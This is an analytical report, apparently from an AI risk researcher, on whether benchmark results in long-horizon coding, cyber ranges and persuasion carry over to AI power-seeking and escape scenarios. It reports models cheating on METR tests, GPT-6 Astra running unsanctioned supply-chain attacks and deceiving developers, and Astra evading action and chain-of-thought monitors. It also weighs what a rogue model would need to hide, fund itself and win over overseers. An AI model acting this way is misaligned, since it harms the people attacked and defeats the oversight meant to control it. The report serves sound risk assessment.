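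METR's November 2026 update, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This figure is third-hand, so it is best treated as a rough estimate.

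### One model, three horizons

A model's measured time horizon can depend heavily on the scoring rule, as it does for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) evaluated the model in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR considers it cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate work containing hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests.

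| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the highest value is nearly seven working weeks. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three values as a robust measurement. It judged from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals.

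These differences affect any scenario that uses the number. If a step in a scenario would take an expert 40 hours, and k is 1 as before, the model's chance of completing it is about 22%, 64% or 87%, depending on the rule. The chances of completing three such steps in a row, if they are independent, are about 1%, 26% and 66%. An analyst who used only the first number from METR's post might dismiss a path that is more likely than not under the third.

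Which rule is right depends on the step. METR's standard rule suits a step in which the model has to build something that works, such as software for managing hundreds of servers, because there is no hidden answer to steal. It could be too strict for a step that consists of getting past a restriction. There, finding a route that the designers had overlooked is the very skill required, and some of the runs that METR marked as failures demonstrated it. But finding a bug in a test is much weaker evidence about a network with people watching it. (That the model cheated when the tasks forbade it is evidence about propensity, and the horizon doesn't measure that.)

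### Rebuilding whole programs

MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research organisation Epoch AI, contains much longer tasks. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include interpreters, compression tools and cryptographic software, and the agent may have to write its version in any of six programming languages. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, the new version must reproduce the original's output exactly, including on tests that the agent never sees.

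One of the programs, gotree, is a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI assistance would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it, or 80 to 680 hours at 40 hours a week. That is far above the 16 hours at which METR's warning begins. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI's estimate is rough, whereas METR's human times mostly come from people who did the tasks. Even so, the contrast suggests that a model's time horizon depends on the kind of work.

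Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall solve rate, at 56%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the benchmark's more favourable finding that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and four more had a run scoring over 99%. This count uses the best run for each program, so like the ten-attempt scores in RepliBench, it shows what is possible rather than how reliably models succeed. The Decoder adds that every model still fails on the most complex tasks.

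Models may also have seen the original programs during training, since the code is public. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs with no signs of memorisation and failed on others that had them. Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain most of the success, but Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

The benchmark's budget is unusually generous, since many coding tests allow only $1 to $10 per task. One run lasted 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). This is the clearest evidence here that an agent can be left working for weeks, though a long run may still fail. Newer models do well on a related test, Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), which asks models to rewrite working programs in another language. At the end of October, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra all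 scored between 67% and 70%.

Results are weaker when an agent has to keep building on its own earlier work. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* describes a benchmark of 36 problems split into 196 checkpoints, which measures how code deteriorates as agents extend it. The three highest-ranked runs, by GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, solved 69% to 74% of checkpoints when only the core tests counted, but only 14% to 16% by the strictest measure. A program that does its main job but has many small faults might be good enough for a long campaign, or one of the faults might expose the campaign.

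### Work that is hard to check

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises an assessment of the most capable models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. When progress was easy to verify, as in reimplementing a program, finding security flaws or making code faster, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries. METR based these findings on six benchmarks, information from the companies, public evidence and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. The breadth of evidence is a strength, but METR gave a judgement rather than a score, so it is hard to say how far short the agents fell.

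Kinniment and colleagues' update reports on tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Yet according to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless a design can be passable without being one that the staff would use. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Matt Putz, a contributor, expects that trends on tasks like these will remain hard to establish.

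AI companies' own records show a similar gap. Naam reports that models doing real work inside the companies reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He says a general index of AI capability would predict horizons 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap is expected, because METR times people who are new to a project. Naam estimates that this accounts for up to a tenfold difference and attributes much of the rest to the messiness of real work.

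His comparison is less reliable than the ratios suggest. The predicted horizons are extrapolations, and he adjusted OpenAI's figure himself to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. METR's chart gives a measured value of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a different company's model. That is about 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's, so the gaps are large but smaller than those he found using predicted horizons. Employees also choose which tasks to give the models, and may pick the ones they find awkward themselves. The direction of the finding is probably right, since OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks assigned by employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original collection.

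Research inside Anthropic fits this pattern too. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR studied this research for 11 weeks and found that people remained in control and used AI mostly as an assistant. METR still attributed most of a near doubling in the pace of progress to AI and saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. A model can therefore contribute a great deal while people decide what is worth doing, but a power-seeking system would have to make those decisions itself.

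Some apparent failures of judgement matter less for power-seeking. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. That makes it a poor assistant, but a system pursuing its own goal would need to judge which actions serve that goal rather than what a user wants. Testing how well a system follows vague instructions measures this judgement only indirectly.

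### From coding projects to a campaign against opponents

There are good reasons to expect that some of the skills a model needs to rebuild a program over two weeks would also help it evade a security team for two weeks. Long coding projects require an agent to keep track of what it has done, notice when something has broken and change its approach. METR describes its typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems, which is also a fair description of running servers under pressure. METR also found similar upward trends in other domains, though at different absolute levels.

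Much of a campaign is also easy to check. An agent can tell whether a server responds or a payment goes through, and in Palisade's replication experiments it could check whether its copy worked. A long campaign may also consist of many short tasks. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so an agent that can divide a month's work into short, independent jobs may not need a month-long time horizon.

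The strongest reason for doubt is the difference in feedback. An agent rebuilding a program can run it, compare the output and easily try again. An agent in hiding might make a mistake on the third day that someone notices on the tenth, and it may not find out until its servers are shut down. Newsroom America also notes that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, has driven progress in coding and mathematics because software can check the answers there. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, and both problems arise in judging whether a hiding place was well chosen.

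Opponents make a task even harder because they respond to what the agent does. The program that an agent reproduces in MirrorCode doesn't change during the task, but a security team that finds one copy of an agent will look for others. METR's results also suggest that scores fall as tasks become more realistic. Agents did worse on its messier tasks, and their measured performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

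The sceptical case also has a transfer problem. Marking philosophical arguments and designing AI tests have little in common with evading a search, so poor results on them are weak evidence that a model would be caught. The best evidence on how models handle opponents is METR's broader judgement about stealth and adversaries, but it dates from the first half of 2026, before models such as GPT-6 Astra. A campaign also needs less strategy when the defenders aren't looking for it, so a model with poor strategy but excellent technical skills could keep one going for a long time.

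The case for transfer is therefore convincing for carrying out a plan, but much less convincing for choosing one or adapting it to an opponent. An analyst could reasonably use MirrorCode results to estimate the success rate for a step such as writing the software that manages stolen servers, but should not apply that rate to the whole campaign. METR similarly concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but not defend it against a determined effort to shut it down.

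| What the scenario needs | Closest test | Result | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks of coherent work | MirrorCode | Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a program that would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks (Epoch AI) | Small for checkable software; models still fail on the most complex programs |
| Recovery from errors | Extending one's own code over many checkpoints | 69–74% of checkpoints on core tests, 14–16% by the strictest measure (Snorkel AI) | Moderate for faults in code; unknown for mistakes that the agent can't undo |
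| Choosing a strategy without feedback | Designing AI evaluations | "Borderline above the bar", but no design that METR's staff found useful (Newsroom America) | Large, though smaller than a year earlier; the test is far from a real campaign |
| Anticipating opponents | Open-ended challenges and company evidence | Significantly weaker than on checkable software (METR) | Probably the largest, but without a score |

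## Cyber operations

METR's assessment of early 2026 put finding security flaws among the easily checked tasks that AI agents do well. This skill would also be useful to a system seeking power. A model running outside its developer's control needs computers, money, and access to systems it isn't authorized to use, and hacking can provide all three. Hacking could also help the model get past its restrictions in the first place, or later break into the systems of the people searching for it.

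Hacking appears under many of a fault tree's OR junctions, where any one of several routes is enough. It is rarely the only route, but better hacking skills give a model more options at nearly every stage of a scenario.

### From puzzles to real software

The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model has to find a weakness in a small target and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete its expert-level puzzles before April 2025, and that a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives success rates on AISI's advanced tasks of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The difference between the two Mythos Preview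 figures matters little because both are far above zero.

Puzzles are quick to run and easy to score, but *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) criticises them as unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing the monitoring that defenders use. Every puzzle also contains a weakness to find, which is not guaranteed in real software.

Some testers use real software. FrontierCyber, a benchmark from the AI security company Irregular, includes challenges that a model can solve only by discovering a new flaw or by exploiting a known one in a realistic set-up. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the easy, medium and hard challenges. Most of the medium and hard ones remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top tier, Elite. However, Astra also found and exploited several zero-days (flaws not yet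 known to the software's makers), some of them in widely used software.

How worrying this is depends on the step in the scenario. If any computer will do, the model can try many targets, and its failures would hardly matter. A single zero-day in popular software might give it access to thousands of machines. If the model has to get into one particular system, such as the server that monitors it, its low success rate on difficult targets matters much more.

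### The Last Ones

An attack on a company usually requires dozens of separate steps across many machines. To test whether models can carry out such attacks, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack safely. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network, and the full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

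Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and never finished. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 initially finished in 2 of 10 attempts, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports 3 of 10 in the May results.

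Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%, so the range alone doesn't establish that the newer Mythos Preview was better. A second range gives some support. In "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the earlier version had failed every time, and the newer one succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. (The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure said little about its skill with industrial ones.)

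The Last Ones had no active defenders and none of the usual defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. Results were still improving when each attempt reached its limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes), so longer attempts might have gone further.

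### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which took five months to build. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. Unlike The Last Ones, the range contained no planted route for an attacker. The model started with a network connection but no login details, and its task was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

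GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports a time of 5 hours and 18 minutes, presumably from one unusually fast run. Twelve successes out of twelve are far stronger evidence than six out of ten, but they are still consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%.

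The models worked in a way that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services behaved, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This is relevant to the doubts about judgement in the previous section because the models had to choose their own approach over many hours. However, they got quick feedback from the network on whether an idea had worked.

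Zero Energy had some defences, including automated protection on individual machines, but no human or AI security team to investigate alarms and respond. AISI had also turned off one important Windows security feature for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they effectively began inside the network.

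AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a fair description of the models' ability to find a way through a network, since a larger budget or better software around the model could improve the results. It does not hold for attacks on defended companies, where a security team could make the success rate lower than in AISI's test. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC likewise thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, but says the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

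### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Developers use results like these to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has two cyber levels. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the High level if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do so by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI first treated a model as reaching this level in February 2026.

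For Critical, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model has to meet at least one of two conditions:

- it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human intervention;
- it can devise new attack strategies against hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

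OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at this level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, a component of Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and discovered two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

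These results are impressive but only partly match the first condition. One browser and one operating system are not "many" systems, and OpenAI doesn't explain how much the experts contributed. Its plain-language summary describes a model working without a person guiding each step, which is a lower bar than no human intervention. The challenges Astra failed in Irregular's tests also suggest that it often fails against hardened software.

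The second condition has better support, most of it published later. In Zero Energy, both Astra models received only an objective and devised their own way through a hardened network. Anews reports that AISI's researchers said the findings supported the Critical designation for both models. The designation concerns what Astra can do "with the right tools and access". It does not cover whether Astra could avoid detection by a security team or would attack anything unasked.

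### Attacks outside the task

Before Astra's release, AISI ran the model in a simulated security test in which some systems were in scope and others, including simulated targets on the internet, were not. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on, against out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none. In some runs, Astra used fake identities to deceive the software's developers.

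AISI obtained these percentages with the classifiers that normally block such activity switched off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the model had no internet access and received a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have encouraged it to look for another way. According to Help Net Security, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply left the decision to the model. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

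A run counted only if the model decided to attack and the attack succeeded, so the percentages mix propensity with capability. For example, if Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had each tried in 40% of runs, success rates of about 73% and 16% per try would produce the published figures with no difference in propensity. The models probably differ in propensity as well as skill, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models.

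The two models ranked in the opposite order in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI gave them very hard tasks alongside tempting targets in the surrounding security systems, and GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests while Astra never did. A model's behaviour in one simulated setting is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another. AISI also cautions that Astra may have behaved differently once it noticed signs of a simulation. It says only that it is "possible" the model would attempt such attacks outside a simulation. Incidents such as the July break-in at Hugging Face provide separate evidence on that question.

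### When the AI acts for itself

Most cyber thresholds were written with a human attacker in mind. OpenAI's High level covers models that make cyber operations easier to scale up, and the EU's Code of Practice lists cyber offence and loss of control as separate risks. *Path to Astra* considers both malicious people using the model and the model taking unauthorised actions on its own, but OpenAI applies the same capability threshold to each. A model acting for itself is in a different position from a criminal who uses it, even though the technical skill may be the same.

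A power-seeking model has no human operator, whereas a person who misuses a model can choose the victim, supply accounts and equipment, and step in when the model gets stuck. A score that depends on such help overstates what a model could do by itself. Zero Energy avoids this problem because nobody assisted the models during a run, but AISI still chose the target, supplied the starting machine and paid for the computing. Switching off the safeguards makes the test less realistic for a criminal, who would have to get past them, but more realistic for a model running on servers without its developer's classifiers. Open-weight models can already run this way, and AISI found that two of the best in 2026 matched the cyber skills of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier.

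A model also has more to lose from being noticed than a criminal gang does. A gang whose attack fails can usually try another company, but a model that its developer catches might be shut down or retrained, and its successors might face tighter controls. An attacker who wants only to copy some files can sometimes rely on speed instead of stealth. It may finish before anyone responds, since 15.4 hours is well under the ten days that the median company takes to detect an intrusion. But a model that needs to run on stolen servers for months can't rely on speed.

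While the model is still on its developer's systems, it has to hide from the developer as well as the victim. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitors that check Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade these monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage without being caught by them. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information. These results are evidence of some ability to hide from a developer, but they don't show whether Astra could hide from a company's security team. The cyber ranges didn't test either ability.

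An attack like the one on Zero Energy costs $168 per successful run, which a person with a bank account could easily pay. A model that has escaped would need to earn or steal the money, or run on stolen hardware that is powerful enough, which Air and colleagues expected to be hard to find. A model that misbehaves during its ordinary work doesn't have this problem, because its developer or customer already pays for the computers it uses.

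Such a model may also start with inside access. Getting into a network can be a large part of a criminal's work, but an AI agent that writes code for a company already has an account there and can read internal files. Even an agent in a sealed test environment may learn a lot about its surroundings. In April 2026, AISI reported that an open-source agent in one of its test environments had identified the Institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the Institute's research.

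The setup error in Zero Energy started models inside the network, so the result overstates how well they would do as outside attackers. An agent already working in a company would start from a similar position, and might also have login details that the tested models lacked. AISI plans to test both starting positions in future versions, which would help to separate the two cases.

### Bottlenecks for a different attacker

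A framework that Google DeepMind published in 2025 helps identify which test results carry over to real attacks. It divides cyberattacks into stages and looks for those where AI would most reduce the effort required. AI help changes little at a stage that human attackers already find easy. But if a stage takes weeks of scarce expertise, a model that can do it in hours could make a whole class of attacks more common. Testers should therefore concentrate on the stages that take human attackers the most time and expertise.

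An analysis of costs works well for misuse, because the comparison is with what people can do without AI. For a model acting alone, the question is whether it can complete a stage at all, however easy that stage is for a person. Opening a bank account takes a criminal little time, so an analysis of costs might leave it out, but a model that can't open one may have no way to pay for a server. The table applies this test to the main requirements of an attack.

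| Requirement | For a human attacker using AI | For a model acting for itself | How far current results carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Scarce expertise, so AI can save a great deal | Needs the same skill | Mostly; Astra found unknown flaws in real software (OpenAI, Irregular) |
| Moving through a network | Hours or days of skilled work | Needs the same skill | Well for networks without a security team (AISI) |
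| Getting in at first | Often difficult | May already have access | Depends on where the model starts; both AISI ranges began with some access |
| Choosing targets and aims | Easy for a person | Must do it alone | Poorly; the testers set the goal |
| Staying unnoticed | Important, but failure may be affordable | Vital for a long campaign, and may include hiding from the developer | Poorly; no security team in either range |
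| Money, accounts and hardware | Usually available | Must obtain them, unless someone else is paying | Not at all; replication tests cover some of this |

A single threshold for both misuse and power-seeking can therefore understate or overstate the risk of power-seeking. A model below High might give skilled criminals little help but still do serious damage from inside a company that had given it broad access. A model at Critical might be unable to keep itself running for a month, even if it could break into almost any unguarded network.

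## Persuasion

A model that can't break into a system might persuade someone who has access to let it in. Persuasion could also help where hacking is little use, such as when a government is deciding whether to restrict AI or an engineer is deciding whether to switch a model off. In power-seeking scenarios, models use persuasion to win over a few people with access, shift public opinion, and make overseers trust them. These tasks differ so much that a strong test result on one may be weak evidence of ability at another.

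### What each job requires

A model might try to persuade an employee who can approve a cloud account or copy a file. It may need only one person to act once, in which case the persuasion has to last a few minutes. The employee could resist strongly, because the act might break a rule and cost them their job. If the model needs lasting help, such as someone who keeps paying for its servers, that person has months to develop doubts.

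Public opinion involves millions of people, none of whom matters much individually. A shift of one or two percentage points could decide a close vote, but it would have to last until the vote while opponents argued the other side. Few people would be wary of being persuaded, though many would not bother to listen.

Overseers are a small group of engineers, auditors and managers whose job includes doubting the system. They can check its claims against logs, and a single sceptic may be enough to expose it, so the system has to keep persuading them for as long as it has something to hide. But it may work with them every day and could earn their trust simply by doing good work, which tests of conversation don't measure.

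### Personal details and facts

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 people for ten-minute online debates against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than when the opponent was a person without them (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). When GPT-4 didn't have the details, its advantage was 22% and not statistically significant.

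The original paper concluded that the personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive, but that conclusion rested partly on a calculation error. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) report that the difference between GPT-4 with and without the details is not statistically significant (P = 0.07). The details may still have helped, since the estimated increase in the odds was 49%, but the experiment was too small to show it.

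A much larger study suggests that such details help only slightly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They then compared opinions, on a 100-point scale, with those of people who hadn't had a persuasive conversation. Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average. Other changes mattered more:

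- Ten times as much computing power in training went with a gain of about 1.6 points.
- Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently after the initial stage, differed by 3.5 points.
- Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.
- A second model that picked the most promising of at least 12 draft replies raised a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.

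By contrast, *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* found no significant difference between GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 models, but it included only three to five studies of each and could easily have missed a real difference.

In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a tester who used a plain instruction would have underestimated what the same model could do, so elicitation matters. The newer GPT-4o was also less accurate when it concentrated on facts, with 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims.

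### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who were good at persuasion. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants typically spent 14 minutes discussing one of ten British policy questions by text with a person or a model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The figures below are points on a 100-point scale of agreement.

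| Human persuaders | Background | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 people, roughly the top tenth of a persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people, typically with about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
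| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, received pay for their research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They still lost, apparently because the AI could supply so much more information. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and tied with the coached debaters.

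The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, Claude increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, a little over a threefold difference. Claude used a different strategy than in the policy conversations, because earlier research had found that what changes people's attitudes may not change what they do. An analyst therefore shouldn't assume that a model that scores high on changing opinions is equally good at getting people to act.

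Most of the effect disappeared with time. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Claude's effect on donations had also disappeared when participants received a new bonus after about four and a half months. This decay would not matter in a scenario where someone hands over a password during the conversation, but it might in one that depends on a vote the following year.

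### Advice with a hidden aim

Participants in those experiments could usually see which way their partner was arguing, but a system misleading its overseers would have to hide its aim. A Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to that situation. It gave Gemini 3 Pro covert goals in conversations about public policy, investment and health. The study had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, about a third of whom read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

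In the investment task, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one after talking to a model that secretly favoured one of the funds. They then chose whether to stake a small bonus on their decision. The model was most effective in this task and least effective in the health task, where it was sometimes worse than the cards. The investment task was also the only one in which it reliably changed people's willingness to commit money. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. If success at selling an investment doesn't predict success at selling a food supplement, it is weak evidence about whether a model could persuade a security reviewer.

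Akbulut and colleagues also compared two sets of instructions. The first told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as stirring up fear or false urgency. The second gave it only the covert goal and told it not to deceive. In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies under the first set and 8.8% under the second. The extra manipulation usually made no significant difference to what people believed or did, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success. A monitor that searches a model's messages for manipulative language could therefore miss much of the persuasion that works.

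### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold exploratory. The definition gives no figure for "substantially", so it is unclear whether a shift of 13 points that shrinks to two would count.

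The wording fits manipulating public opinion better than it fits winning over insiders or gaining an overseer's trust. Winning over one insider might give a model everything it needs without systematically changing anyone's beliefs. An overseer might also trust a model because of ordinary arguments, which Akbulut and colleagues distinguish from manipulation because such arguments leave a person's reasoning intact.

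Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, places harmful manipulation under misuse. Its misalignment section instead has levels for stealth, situational awareness and AI research. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, criticises the framework for relying on the company's internal judgement with limited external accountability. As with the cyber thresholds, treating manipulation as misuse fits a human wrongdoer better than a model acting for itself. Such a model might want to deceive its own developer and might already have the developer's trust.

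### A warned employee, a group and a long campaign

Nearly all of this evidence comes from single conversations with paid volunteers who risked at most a small bonus, and Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence on persuasion as only "weakly plausible". For example, 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues supported it after talking to the AI. Entering 48% in a fault tree as the chance of winning over a reluctant employee would be a mistake, because an employee who hands over a password could lose their job, a risk that volunteers don't face when they change a survey answer.

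Knowing that the other party is an AI may not be enough to protect people from persuasion. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, participants recognised GPT-4 about three times in four, and those who thought they were debating an AI moved further towards its view. This correlation may not be causal, because a well-argued case may also have made people suspect an AI. But an employee with security training also knows which requests are suspicious and can refuse to discuss them. None of these experiments tested people who had been warned in that way.

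Checking a model's claims is probably a better defence than relying on intuition. In the 2026 study, participants' sense of whether their partner had lied had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were false. An overseer who relies on an impression of honesty might do equally badly, but one who compares the model's account with the logs has an advantage the participants lacked. A company could also limit the length and speed of a model's messages to its reviewers. That might remove the AI's lead over skilled human persuaders, though reviewers would still face something as persuasive as a coached debater.

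Requiring two people to approve an action could make persuasion much harder. If a model has a 10% chance of convincing each person, and the chances are independent, it has a 1% chance of convincing both. In practice the two would talk, and they might discover that the model had told them different stories, which would lower its chances. But if the model convinces one of them, that person may persuade a colleague who would never have trusted the model. Akbulut and colleagues tested only one-to-one conversations, and participants in the other experiments had no colleagues to consult either.

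A campaign's effect on public opinion depends heavily on how many people it reaches. By a rough calculation, if one conversation moves a person by 12.9 points, about 8% of the public would have to take part to move average opinion by one point immediately. More than half would have to take part for a one-point change to remain after five to ten months, when the effect on each person is 1.9 points. This assumes that the public would respond as the volunteers did, and that people who change their minds don't influence anyone else. Repeated conversations might make the effect last, but these studies didn't test that. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues also doubted that many people would voluntarily hold long political discussions with an AI outside a survey.

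### Many cheap attempts
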